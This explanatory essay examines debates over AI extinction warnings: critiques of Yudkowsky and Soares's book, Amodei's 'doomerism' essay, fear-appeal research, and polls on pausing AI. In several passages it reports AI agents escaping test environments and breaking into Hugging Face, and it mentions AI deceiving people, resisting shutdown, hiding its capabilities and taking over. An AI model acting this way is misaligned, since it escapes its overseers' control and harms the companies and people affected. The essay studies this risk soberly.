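The case for blunt warnings is partly about honesty and partly a prediction about what works. If bluntness put people off, it would fail as a tactic, but MIRI's staff would still have to decide whether to say what they believe. The blogger Scott Alexander observes in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* that MIRI and its more moderate colleagues both say what they believe, and that each side, "coincidentally", also considers its own message better publicity. This is a reason to be suspicious of both sides' judgments about publicity.

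### The book and its reviewers

Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. Soares wrote in *Eliezer and I wrote a book* that he hoped it would help public figures stop discussing the issue "in hushed tones". The book's thesis has more conditions than its title. According to *IABIED*, a LessWrong page about the book, everyone will die if anyone builds a superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques" and anything like present understanding. The authors add, "We do not mean that as hyperbole."

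In *I enjoyed most of IABIED*, Shlegeris has a good deal of sympathy for the book's qualified thesis, but a "huge problem" with how Yudkowsky and Soares slide between that thesis and the unqualified title, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. To get from the thesis to the title, they would have to show either that superintelligence will arrive in a world much like today's, or that whatever changes before then won't help. By that time, researchers may have spent years with AI systems that are powerful, though not superintelligent, and that misbehave in noticeable ways. Yudkowsky and Soares are confident that this experience wouldn't be enough, but Shlegeris complains that they say almost nothing in the book about why.

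He would have endorsed the weaker claim that it is unclear whether we will survive, that developers should have to show that the chance of extinction is extremely low, and that they aren't on track to do so. That could still justify a halt. He recommends the book anyway, because he knows of nothing half as good for explaining the basic case to laypeople. Mowshowitz's *Book Review* makes the correction by adding "probably", so that the claim reads "If anyone builds it, everyone (probably) dies."

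Clara Collier, who also worries about superintelligence, is much harsher in *More Was Possible*. She points out that Yudkowsky reached the same conclusion in 2006, when he expected programmers to write AI by hand. The book now bases it on the fact that companies grow AI through training. She thinks that if the conclusion stayed the same when the evidence changed this much, it can't rest on that evidence. She also objects that the book uses Sydney, a Microsoft chatbot that tried to break up a journalist's marriage in 2023, as an example of alien behavior without mentioning that companies have since made such hostility rare.

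The agent incidents of 2026 weaken Collier's example, since companies' methods didn't stop agents from breaking into Hugging Face, but they don't refute her complaint. Someone who uses a failure as evidence of danger should mention that engineers largely fixed it, and explain why the fix won't work on a smarter system.

Some reviewers asked mainly whether the book would work. Transformer's *Book Review* imagines a masterpiece that jolts everyone awake and says that this isn't it. The philosopher Will MacAskill worried that the book would do harm even if people believed it. In a comment on Bensinger's *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he put the risk of an AI takeover at about 1% to 40%, and feared that talk of near-certain doom would make people give up or neglect easier ways to reduce the risk. He had failed to persuade someone who could have doubled philanthropic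 spending on AI safety, because this person thought AI safety meant stopping AI and considered that a dumb idea. MacAskill guessed that Yudkowsky's TIME essay was a big factor. He didn't think such effects justified misleading people about one's views, and he was unsure whether the book did more good than harm.

The same exchange shows how a vague phrase can mislead. In his review, MacAskill had called the risk of a misaligned takeover "enormously important", but Rob Bensinger of MIRI portrayed him as more or less telling governments to let it happen. Bensinger later explained that the phrase could have been a polite way of describing a 1 in 10,000 chance. MacAskill had given a range of 1% to 10% on a podcast, which is a hundred to a thousand times higher. Both men had followed the subject for years, and including a number in the review would have prevented the confusion.

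### Amodei on "doomerism"

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei asks people to avoid "doomerism", by which he means the belief that doom is inevitable and, more generally, a "quasi-religious" way of thinking about AI risk. He says some of the least sensible voices became prominent in 2023 and 2024, often through sensationalist social media accounts, and that their language reminded people of religion or science fiction. He thinks this made a backlash inevitable and left the issue polarized. He wants people to admit that they might be wrong and to ask for limited rules until there is stronger evidence.

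In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Mowshowitz calls this a slur, or at best an attack on the person. He objects that Amodei treats a conclusion people have argued for at length as if it were only an attitude. He blames the backlash mainly on powerful economic interests and on people who assumed the danger was overblown because nothing terrible had happened yet. Neither he nor Amodei offers evidence that would separate the effect of tone from these other causes.

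Mowshowitz also thinks restraint can go too far. Amodei writes about "autonomy risks" where he could say that AI might take over or kill everyone, and a reader who would rather not worry can easily miss the point. Mowshowitz's reply to the objection about sounding like science fiction is that any accurate account of a world with powerful AI will sound that way.

His complaint fits the opening of Amodei's essay, which names no one, so a reader can't check whether anyone deserves the description. Later in the essay, Amodei does give reasons, saying that the pessimists assume an AI will pursue one narrow goal, whereas real models pick up many humanlike motives from their training data. Yudkowsky's answer, which Mowshowitz quotes, is that the number of goals doesn't matter, because a superintelligence that aims to make paperclips and staples is as dangerous as one that aims to make only paperclips.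 Calling one side quasi-religious does nothing to settle this disagreement about AI. The charge of believing in inevitable doom also doesn't fit Yudkowsky and Soares, since they are campaigning to prevent what they predict.

Amodei followed his own advice by waiting for stronger evidence before asking for a slowdown in September. People who asked for a halt in 2023 can reply that his standard of evidence made him late.

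### Warning about AI while building it

Insiders who speak frankly face a different objection. When Hubinger gave his estimate of more than 10% in September 2026, he added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to find one. The computer scientist Cal Newport was appalled. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, he complains that employees describe their own product as a weapon of mass destruction that they might set off by accident, yet keep building it. He doubts that agents based on language models can become superintelligent on their own, but his objection doesn't depend on that. He argues that the employees are gambling with everyone's lives if they believe what they say, and frightening people for nothing, or perhaps for publicity, if they don't.

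The usual answer is that other companies would build the technology anyway, so a careful person does more good by working at a leading company. If the risk of extinction were 10% with careful people at the leading companies and 12% without them, staying would be the better choice for someone who wants humanity to survive. But nobody knows the real numbers, and a high salary makes it easier to believe numbers that favor staying.

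Even if the argument is sound and justifies working on AI, it doesn't justify staying silent about the race. A comment on *The title is reasonable* quotes Soares, who finds it weird when people give their own technology a 25% chance of killing everyone but don't add that the world would be better off if someone stopped them all. He thinks an employee who does add this is speaking courageously, even if continuing to build AI is "perhaps a bit cowardly".

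Newport also says the employees declared they had no interest in stopping, but neither post he quotes contains such a declaration. Some of their colleagues had signed the July statement, and within days Amodei called for a slower pace. Newport's headline turns a warning into a threat, which makes it easier to be angry with the employees than to ask whether they are right.

A warning can be true even if the person giving it doesn't act on it. A doctor who smokes can be right about tobacco, though her patients may wonder whether she means it. Coxon's warning was easier to take as sincere because he resigned and gave up his Anthropic shares. Forlini (2026) credits him for this in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, but complains that he offered no proof, named no project to shut down and proposed no law, which left readers anxious and unsure what to do. Part of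 this complaint is unfair, because no leaked email could prove a forecast about 2030. But Coxon also said that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly, and he could have supported that claim with examples.

### Criteria for warnings and reassurances

These disputes suggest six standards. None requires the speaker to sound calm, and a warning that meets all six can still be wrong.

| Criterion | Passes | Fails |
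|---|---|---|
| Probability, date and definition | "About a 10% chance that all humans die by 2036" | "AI could be the end of us" |
| Confidence that matches the evidence | Keeps the conditions attached and says what would change the speaker's mind | Calls a disputed step obvious |
| An open demand | Names the measure and how governments would enforce it | Asks for annual reports while privately wanting a halt |
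| Consistent conduct | Acts on the belief, or explains why not | Helps build the danger and never says whether anyone should stop |
| A fair account of opponents | Names them and gives a summary they would accept | Calls unnamed people "quasi-religious" |
| No threats or contempt | Attacks the argument | Calls people deranged |

Hubinger's post does well on the first criterion. Yudkowsky and Soares's book does worse on confidence than on openness about its demand. Alexander would have described its provision for military strikes as the standard arms control playbook and moved on quickly, to give hostile critics less to attack. Yudkowsky and Soares made the provision impossible to miss. Their approach is better on this point because readers should know what they are being asked to support.

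Confidence is the hardest to judge, because people who disagree about AI also disagree about how much the evidence supports. Arithmetic helps a little, since being 95% sure of a conclusion that needs five independent steps requires being about 99% sure of each. Alexander guesses that MIRI puts the risk at 95% to 99%. Its staff could reply that no single step is essential because many routes lead to extinction, but they would then have to show that the routes don't all depend on one doubtful assumption. Shlegeris's example of such an assumption is that nothing researchers learn before superintelligence will be enough.

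Fairness is easier to test, because a speaker can ask someone else to compare a summary with the original. Shlegeris asked AI models about Bensinger's account of MacAskill's review, and their responses described the account as inaccurate and unfair.

People who say there is nothing to worry about should meet the same standards. Bengio, in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, wants very strong evidence before anyone concludes this, because so much is at stake. Calling the danger unlikely is therefore not enough. Alexander gives examples of reassurances that fail immediately, such as citing one failed prediction of disaster as if it refuted all the others, or saying the real danger is something else, as if there could be only one.

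Amodei's January essay fails in a milder way. He wrote that if people act decisively and carefully, "our odds are good". He has also put the chance of things going really, really badly at 25%, and few readers would guess that good odds might mean three in four. Conduct matters here too, so a company that calls its models safe should be willing to let outsiders test them.

The label "doomer" fails by nearly every standard. It could apply to Hubinger, Irving and Yudkowsky, though their estimates are far apart, and using it doesn't show whether any of them is right. Amodei at least defines the term, but his definition combines a belief about the odds with a style of thinking, and a person can have either without the other. Soares's word "cowardly" has a similar problem, because it relies on a guess about motives. Shlegeris replied that the people he knows who worked on SB 1047 are perfectly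 happy to call the companies' lack of constraints ridiculous.

### Rewriting a warning and a reassurance

An overconfident warning might read like this invented example:

> AI will kill us all within a few years. This is obvious to anyone who has studied it, and the cowards who run the labs know it. Shut it all down.

If the speaker's real estimate is 30%, a version that passes could be:

> I think there is roughly a 30% chance that AI kills everyone by 2040 if companies continue as they are. That is a judgment, and most AI researchers surveyed give lower figures. OpenAI lost control of agents that then broke into Hugging Face, and I expect smarter agents to be better at hiding what they do. As far as we know, none has yet tried to seize power permanently. If the next few generations stay under control, even when experts try hard to catch them misbehaving, I will lower my estimate. I want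 the US and China to stop training more capable models until independent experts are satisfied that we can control them. Inspectors should check data centers, and countries that refuse should lose access to chips. I have turned down jobs at AI companies for this reason. Opponents of a halt fear that less careful developers would catch up, and I don't have a complete answer.

An evasive reassurance is usually shorter:

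> We take safety extremely seriously. Doomsday scenarios are science fiction, and responsible innovation will ensure that AI benefits everyone.

An executive who privately puts the risk at 3% could say:

> I put the chance that AI kills everyone by 2040 at about 3%, though that is a guess. We don't yet know how to guarantee that a system smarter than us would do what we want. I expect dangerous behavior to show up in weaker models first, where we can study it and fix it. People who are more worried say that a clever enough model would hide that behavior, and they may be right. I oppose a halt because I think foreign rivals would carry on. But I support a law that lets inspectors stop us from training or using a dangerous model. We are also giving outside evaluators full access this month. If they catch a model concealing what it can do, we will stop training it.

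The revised warning no longer claims certainty or calls the executives cowards, and its demand is now specific enough to debate. The revised reassurance is more frightening than the original. The speakers' estimates still differ by a factor of ten, but one main reason is now clear. They disagree about whether weaker models will reveal the danger in time. Researchers can look for evidence on that question, while the charge of cowardice could not have been settled by experiment.

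Both rewrites are too long for a placard or a book cover, but a slogan is fair if it claims no more than the long version supports. Someone who puts the risk at 30% can fairly say "AI could well kill everyone, so stop building it", but not "AI will kill everyone". The executive could say "We think the risk is small, and inspectors can check our work" if inspectors really can check it.

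## How do people respond to extinction warnings and proposed halts?

A fair, carefully worded warning can still leave people unmoved, or frighten them without changing what they do. Psychologists have tested frightening messages since the 1950s, mostly about health, and at least one team has tested warnings about AI. Since 2023, pollsters have asked Americans about pausing AI, and most respondents have supported a pause. But the size of the majority depends so much on the question that supporters and opponents of a halt can both cite the same poll.

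### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Many critics of extinction warnings think they distract from the harm AI already does, such as biased decisions, fake pornography and lost jobs. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 editorial in the journal *Nature* that told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this objection in three online experiments in 2024, with 9,300 Americans and 1,500 Britons. A control group read nothing. The other participants read five headlines with short opening texts about AI's threat to humanity's survival, its current harms, or its benefits, depending on their group.

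The extinction headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The headlines didn't reliably reduce concern about present harms, and in the first experiment they raised it slightly, by 0.18 points. Even after reading about extinction, participants thought present harms were more likely than an existential catastrophe.

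In the second experiment, however, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After a correction for testing many hypotheses, this drop narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The third experiment, which had more participants, found a small rise that could easily be chance. The three experiments had 69 registered hypotheses in total, so a few misleading results were likely.

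These experiments took place two years before the AI incidents of 2026 and measured opinions minutes after people read a few headlines. The second also measured support for AI policies, but the article mainly reports beliefs about risk. It therefore provides good evidence that alarming headlines make a catastrophe seem somewhat more possible, but little evidence about whether they increase support for a halt.

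The experiments also don't show what happens inside governments. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that they leave open how extinction talk affects funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI have made documented harms less visible. A legislature with time for only one AI bill has to choose whether to address extinction or deepfakes, even though citizens can easily worry about both.

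Critics would need evidence of cause and effect to show that this has happened. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) considers the claim that talk of extinction produced the hype and investment around AI, and finds that ChatGPT's success is a simpler explanation. It accepts that technology executives can distract from present harms when they resist regulation and offer to regulate themselves, and that warnings can distract if they are abstract, concern only future systems and explicitly play down what AI does today.

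Campaigners can avoid that kind of warning. The agents that broke into Hugging Face harmed a real company and showed how people might lose control of AI. A law requiring companies to contain their agents would address both problems. Extinction risk and present harms compete more directly for research budgets, because money for studying superintelligence might otherwise pay for studying bias.

### Fear and health

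A fear appeal is a message that tries to persuade by describing a danger to the audience. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined results from 248 samples totaling more than 27,000 people. Some received a frightening message, and the rest received a milder one or none. On average, the frightening messages moved attitudes, intentions and behavior toward the recommended action by 0.29 standard deviations. This modest effect means that the average person who got the frightening message was more persuaded than about 61% of the comparison group.

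Some psychologists had predicted that too much fear would make people stop listening. The meta-analysis didn't support this, since very frightening messages did no worse on average than moderately frightening ones. It also found no circumstances in which fear appeals generally backfired, although some individual experiments had negative results. The messages worked better when they stressed both how bad the danger was and how likely it was to affect the audience. They also worked better when they asked for a single action, such as getting vaccinated, than when they asked for a lasting change of habits.

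Frightening messages were also more effective when they told people that the recommended action would work or that they were able to take it. In Wong and Cappella's experiment, which the meta-analysis includes, a frightening message had almost no effect on people's intentions without such a statement (−0.01 standard deviations) and a large effect with one (0.81).

Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, analyzed 158 comparisons with nearly 20,000 people. Fear appeals had a larger effect when they included a statement that the remedy works, but telling people that they could carry it out made no detectable difference. The second finding is less secure because only one of the studies varied the two statements independently.

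If the same is true of AI, campaigners should spend more time explaining why a halt would work than telling people how easy it is to call a senator. Many people who accept that AI is dangerous still doubt that China would stop, and frightening descriptions of superintelligence don't address that doubt.

Most of this research measures what people think or intend, which is easier to change than what they do. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviews 54 articles and finds that fear appeals generally improved attitudes and intentions. Only one of the studies checked whether people got vaccinated, and it found that the frightening message made no difference.

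### Dire warnings about the climate

In *Apocalypse Soon?* (2011), psychologists Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer argued that dire warnings can make people deny a danger. They thought apocalyptic climate predictions threaten people's belief that the world is fair and stable, and that people protect this belief by doubting the science. The Association for Psychological Science describes their two experiments in *Dire Messages About Global Warming Can Backfire, Study Shows*.

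In the first experiment, 97 students at Berkeley read an article about global warming. All the articles began with the same facts, but half ended with apocalyptic consequences and half with possible solutions. Students who read the apocalyptic ending became more skeptical about global warming, especially if they believed strongly in a just world. In the second experiment, 45 volunteers watched a video that showed children in danger from global warming. Half of them had first unscrambled sentences about justice prevailing, to make them think of the world as fair. These volunteers were more skeptical afterward and less willing to reduce their carbon footprint.

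Both samples are very small, and neither experiment isolates the effect of gloom. The two articles in the first experiment differed both in tone and in whether they offered a solution, so the lack of a solution may have caused the negative effect. In the second experiment, everyone saw the same frightening video, so this can't show whether a milder one would have worked better. The researchers warned mainly about fear appeals "not coupled with a clear solution", which fits the health research fairly well.

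A much larger study, *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024), found that the same message can succeed by one measure and fail by another. It tested 11 ways of encouraging people to act on climate change, with 59,440 participants in 63 countries. One of the 11 aimed to provoke negative emotions. The control group read a passage from a literary text.

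| What the researchers measured | Effect of negative emotions | Most effective approach |
|---|---|---|
| Willingness to share climate information online | Up 12.1%, the largest gain | Negative emotions |
| Support for climate policy | Lower among people with low or moderate belief in climate change | Writing a letter to someone in a future generation (up 2.6%) |
| Trees planted through a tedious online task | Apparently lower | None beat the control group |

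In the tree-planting task, participants searched through numbers for particular combinations, and the researchers paid to plant a real tree for each completed page. Fatigue probably caused some of the decline, because the approaches that reduced tree planting also took the longest. But some of the negative effects remained after the researchers adjusted for time.

A campaign that judged its messages by how often people shared them would therefore have chosen the gloomy one. It would have reached more people but lost support for its policies among the doubters it most needed to persuade.

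### How much of this applies to AI?

Nobody can protect themselves from a misaligned superintelligence by changing their own habits, the way a smoker can reduce her risk of cancer by quitting. Only companies and governments can stop its development, and most people can do little more than vote, donate or campaign.

Fear may be less persuasive when the danger is shared. In Bigsby and Albarracín's results, fear appeals about cancer had an effect of 0.55 standard deviations, while those about the environment had an effect of 0.06, the smallest of ten topic groups. A 1965 experiment by Powell, which Tannenbaum and colleagues include, found a large effect on attitudes when the threat was to the listener's family (0.84) and none when it was to the nation (0.01). Both results are weak evidence, because the environmental figure comes from only 11 comparisons and each of Powell's figures comes from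 fewer than 30 people.

Climate change is a closer comparison than cancer because, like AI risk, it needs governments to act together. But people can reduce their own emissions, and they have had decades to take sides on climate change. Americans have not yet divided over AI in the same way. Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, found that 85% of Democrats and 84% of Republicans considered AI at least somewhat risky for society. Gloomy messages about AI may therefore alienate fewer people than gloomy messages about the climate, at least until the parties adopt opposing positions.

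The advice to explain how the remedy works probably applies to AI warnings too, since people have little reason to support a costly measure they expect to fail. This is an inference from other topics, though. Hoes and Gilardi varied the kind of risk in their headlines, but to advise campaigners properly, researchers would have to keep the danger constant and vary the remedy or the messenger, for instance by comparing a proposed treaty with a pause by the US alone.

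### How many Americans would support a halt?

The first polls followed the March 2023 open letter that asked for a six-month pause. YouGov found that 58% to 61% of Americans supported a pause on some kinds of AI development and 19% to 23% opposed it. Rethink Priorities, a research organization, asked 2,444 adults a similar question that April and found less support.

In the fall of 2025, the Future of Life Institute, which organized the letter, published a poll of 2,000 adults conducted by the firm Bryson Gillette. Almost two thirds wanted an immediate pause, according to its report, *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025). The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports the institute's own June 2026 survey of 1,007 likely voters, which compared a ban with other policies.

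In September 2026 the progressive polling firm Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely voters about the Sanders-Casar bill. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reports that 68% supported it, including 63% of Republicans. The firm published this result one day after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, so the poll probably reflects little of the alarm that followed.

| Poll | Date | Proposal | Result |
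|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, reported by Rethink Priorities | Spring 2023 | Pause some AI development | 58–61% for, 19–23% against |
| Rethink Priorities | April 2023 | A similar pause, with a mention of leaders who disagree | 51% for, 25% against |
| Future of Life Institute | Fall 2025 | Immediate pause on advanced AI until proven safe | 64% for |
| AI Policy Institute | June 2026 | Temporary ban on more powerful AI, or no regulation | 63% ban, 17% no regulation |
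| AI Policy Institute | June 2026 | The same ban, or mandatory safety standards | 21% ban, 66% standards |
| AI Policy Institute | June 2026 | No AI smarter than humans until companies can show control | 82% agree, 8% disagree |
| Data for Progress, reported by Common Dreams | September 2026 | Pause advanced AI and permanently ban superintelligence | 68% for, 25% against |

Most of these organizations have a position on AI or on politics more broadly. Their numbers can still be accurate, but the organizations have some choice over which questions to ask and which answers to put in the headline.

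### What changes the answers

Support for a ban depends more on the alternative offered than on anything else in the table. The AI Policy Institute asked twice about the same temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's, which would last until research proves them safe. The ban won easily, with 63% support, when the alternative was no regulation, but lost badly, with 21%, when the alternative was mandatory standards. Support for banning local data centers also fell, from 57% to 38%, once voters could choose data centers with safety rules. The institute concludes that voters are mostly rejecting unregulated AI, and that few of them want a ban for its own sake.

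This is a reasonable reading, but the question described the standards very favorably, as requiring guardrails against extreme risks, including AI that evades human control. If a law could guarantee that protection, there would be little need for a ban. People who want a halt think nobody yet knows how to build such guardrails, and the question doesn't measure what voters would prefer if that is true.

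The 82% who don't want companies to build AI smarter than humans until they can control it and the 21% who chose the ban are compatible results. The ban would have stopped anything more powerful than today's systems, and someone can want a better coding assistant without wanting a superintelligence. The form of the question probably matters too, because people tend to agree with a reasonable-sounding statement when a pollster reads it to them, but they have to give something up when choosing between two policies.

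**Conditions for ending the halt.** Many people who oppose superintelligence now would accept it if it were proven safe. In the Future of Life Institute's poll, 64% opposed building superhuman AI, either for good or until someone proves that people can control it safely. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports that 30% chose "never", so about 34% wanted to wait for proof. For AI at the level of human experts, 40% wanted to wait for proof of safety and only 17% chose "never".

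In 2025, less than a third of Americans chose a permanent ban on superintelligence as their preferred policy, yet in 2026, 68% of voters supported a bill that included one along with a pause. Opinion may have changed in between, but the questions also differed. Data for Progress asked about both measures together, so its result can't show how many people would support the ban alone. Some supporters may have wanted the pause and accepted the rest of the bill.

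Rethink Priorities found less support for a pause than YouGov did, and suspected that its more neutral wording was the reason. It told people that "some" technology leaders had signed the letter calling for a pause and that others disagreed, while one of YouGov's versions mentioned more than a thousand signatories. But another of YouGov's versions also included a short opposing statement, and 60% still supported the pause. The difference may have come from the number of signatories mentioned or from the people in the sample.

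People can also know that some experts disagree without knowing the drawbacks of a pause. In Bryson Gillette's survey, 83% called curing diseases a good reason to develop expert-level AI. Some of them might hesitate to support a pause if a pollster told them that a year's pause would postpone new treatments by a year, so 64% support for a pause doesn't mean that 64% would support one whatever its drawbacks.

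About 60% of people in the same survey thought competition with other countries was a good reason to develop advanced AI. Since 64% wanted an immediate pause, at least a fifth must have held both views. They might support a pause only if a treaty also bound China to it. Support for a pause would probably be lower if people were told that China would carry on, but we can't tell from this survey how much lower.

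The answer options can affect poll results even when the question is about AI in general. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), only 39% said that AI does more harm than good, but Gallup let people answer that it does equal amounts of both, and 52% chose that option. Both organizations found that opinion had become more negative since 2025, by 11 points in Quinnipiac's poll and 8 in Gallup's. These trends are more reliable than a comparison between the two polls, because each organization repeated its own question.

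Polls differ on which age group worries most about AI. The AI Policy Institute found that 73% of voters over 65 were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 41% of those under 35. But in Eom and colleagues' survey, the youngest adults were the most likely to call AI very risky for society. Both results may be right, because people can be excited by a technology they consider risky. Differences between the surveys' online panels may also explain part of the gap.

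The Future of Life Institute also reports that people who know more about AI see more danger in it. Among those who scored highest on a quiz about AI, 79% called possible extinction a good reason not to build superhuman AI, compared with 48% of those who scored lowest. But the quiz gave points for knowing that AI can already deceive people and resist being shut down. People who already feared AI were more likely to get those questions right, so the scores partly measured worry about AI.

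### Agreeing with a halt and caring about it

People can support a pause on AI development without worrying much about AI. In an April 2023 Rethink Priorities poll, 51% of respondents supported a pause, but 72% said they worried about AI little or not at all in daily life. When asked for the most likely cause of human extinction, 4% picked AI and 42% picked nuclear war. 9% thought it at least moderately likely that AI would cause extinction within ten years.

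That was before most Americans had used AI much, and worry has probably grown since. By March 2026, 80% told Quinnipiac they were concerned about AI, though only 38% said they were very concerned, and 74% thought the government was doing too little to regulate it. In an AI Policy Institute poll, 74% of voters said AI would become a more important political issue, but that doesn't mean they expected it to decide their own vote.

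People also tend to see AI more as a danger to others than to themselves. In Eom and colleagues' survey, 49% thought it would be very or extremely risky for society, but only 24% thought it would be for themselves. Quinnipiac found that 70% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, while only 30% of employed people worried about losing their own. This could weaken extinction warnings, since fear appeals work better when the audience feels personally at risk. Listeners may accept that a superintelligence that killed everyone would kill them too, and still not feel threatened.

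Americans who want limits on advanced AI do not necessarily dislike the technology. In October 2025, just after the Future of Life Institute's poll, Eom and colleagues ran a survey in which 61% supported research involving AI and half rejected the idea that creating AI is wrong regardless of its benefits. Their survey described AI with examples such as self-driving cars and photo apps, while Bryson Gillette described systems that could outmaneuver human organizations and improve themselves. Someone could easily want more AI of the first kind and still want to pause development of the second.

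In the institute's own poll, 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development and 64% supported an immediate pause, so at least 37% supported both. They may have wanted a pause followed by slow development, or may have approved of anything that sounded careful. A legislator couldn't tell from these answers whether such voters would be satisfied with Amodei's pacing or angry that Congress had rejected the Sanders-Casar bill.

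Opposition to data centers is better evidence that some people will act, because it has already affected elections. Common Dreams reports that William Lawrence won a Democratic nomination for Congress in Michigan partly by appealing to fears about data centers, and now calls for a pause on data centers and AI models. But his voters may have cared mainly about their electricity bills. Quinnipiac found that Americans opposed an AI data center in their own community by 65% to 24%, and 72% of the opponents cited electricity costs. The poll offered only two other reasons, water use and noise, so respondents couldn't choose fear of what AI might become.

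## Which warnings have the public and governments believed?

Since 2023, at least four prominent researchers have left leading AI companies and warned the public about what those companies were building. Geoffrey Hinton was the most distinguished, but Jacob Coxon, who was 27 and almost unknown when he resigned from Anthropic on September 8, 2026, had by far the largest audience.

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compares the departures of people who warned about AI. Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak freely, after deciding that general AI might arrive much sooner than he had thought. Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's work on aligning superintelligence, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Mrinank Sharma, who ran a safeguards team at Anthropic, quit in February 2026 with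 a letter warning that "the world is in peril". He meant several crises, and PC Gamer mocked the letter as vague. Coxon accused OpenAI and Anthropic of "gambling with our lives" and said that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by 2030.

| Speaker | Who backed the warning | What the speaker gave up | Views on X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton, May 2023 | Hundreds of scientists and company heads signed the extinction statement four weeks later | A senior job at Google, at 75 | No comparable figure |
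| Leike, May 2024 | Several other safety researchers left OpenAI around the same time | His job, though he joined Anthropic the same month | 6.1 million |
| Sharma, February 2026 | Press reports name no colleague | His job, after two and a half years | About 1 million in 48 hours, later over 7 million |
| Coxon, September 2026 | Three Anthropic safety researchers | His job and his Anthropic shares | Over 100 million within days, later over 150 million |

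The view counts are rough. The higher figure for Sharma, from The Deep Dive's *Anthropic Safety Head Abandons Tech for Poetry, Warns of Global Crises*, would put him ahead of Leike. X can also count the same person more than once, so Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, probably overstates Coxon's reach by writing that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Even so, Coxon's post had about 20 times as many views as either of the earlier ones. Some of those viewers were laughing at him, and a view doesn't show that the viewer believed the post.

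### What Coxon's colleagues confirmed

Coxon's most quoted claim was about what people inside the companies believe, and three colleagues, who were well placed to know, confirmed that the fear he described was real. Evan Hubinger wrote that Coxon was correct and gave his own estimate of more than 10%. Samuel Marks added that senior employees are generally more worried than junior ones, and Joe Benton called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

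Their replies are much weaker evidence that AI could kill everyone. The three work at the same company, see the same internal results and talk to each other, so their agreement counts for less than if they had reached the same view separately. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, thinks people at the leading companies work with a "religious energy" that distorts their forecasts. He considers extinction too unlikely to be worth discussing, although he takes the risk of AI-caused cyberattacks and biological disasters seriously. But insiders also see models that the public doesn't, and some people outside the companies agree with them. Hinton told the BBC that a 10% risk of extinction seemed a "not unreasonable" estimate, according to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*.

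Coxon also wrote that neither company was acting responsibly, but he offered less evidence for this than his readers may have assumed. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with its competitors, but he feared that the pressure to race would lead it to cut corners later. The Next Web's earlier article, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, explains that he never called the companies' safety work fake. He thought it was inadequate for the pressure they were under, and that private companies shouldn't decide alone whether to build such systems. Several people called him a whistleblower, but a whistleblower normally reports something that an investigator could check, and Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun* notes that he revealed no secrets.

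### What it cost him

Giving something up can show that a speaker is sincere, if an insincere person would be unlikely to give up the same thing. Anthropic's employees have to stay six months before they own their shares, according to Axios' *Scoop*, and Coxon left after four. Someone who only wanted attention could have waited two more months and got the shares too. This is good evidence that he meant what he said, though he still owns shares in OpenAI, and becoming famous probably improved his career prospects.

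A sacrifice is evidence that the speaker is sincere, but it is very weak evidence about AI. People have given up far more than unvested shares for beliefs that turned out to be false. If we were already fairly sure that Coxon was sincere, learning about the shares should hardly change our estimate of the risk.

Personal sacrifice doesn't guarantee an audience either. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticize the company, although he expected to lose shares worth about $1.7 million, most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later said it would let former employees keep their vested shares. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* describes a related dispute that July, when insiders complained that the company's non-disclosure agreements seemed to require staff to get permission before going to regulators. OpenAI denied ever trying to stop staff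 from going to regulators. Kokotajlo was ready to give up more than Coxon, but his departure attracted much less attention.

### Why Coxon's warning spread

Coxon's post had nearly 76 million views after one night, according to ContentGrip's *One resignation, 115 million views, and a Senate briefing*. He told Axios about his lost shares the next day, when the count had already passed 115 million. The shares therefore can't explain the first wave of views, although losing them made him harder to dismiss afterward.

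His colleagues' replies could have mattered earlier. Axios reports that they replied on the first night, while The Next Web dates Hubinger's post to the following day. Newport found the replies more shocking than the resignation, understandably, since people who quit often criticize their employer but senior staff rarely agree with them in public.

Coxon attributed his reach to "a question of timing", pointing to the AI agents that had recently escaped from test environments. OpenAI and Anthropic had announced such incidents about a week apart that summer. Timing would explain why Sharma's letter in February reached fewer people. But more than 1,100 employees signed the July statement soon after the breach of Hugging Face, and it drew a much smaller audience than Coxon did. Either the incidents weren't enough to attract a large audience, or a careful statement from a thousand people spreads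 less well than an alarming one from a single person.

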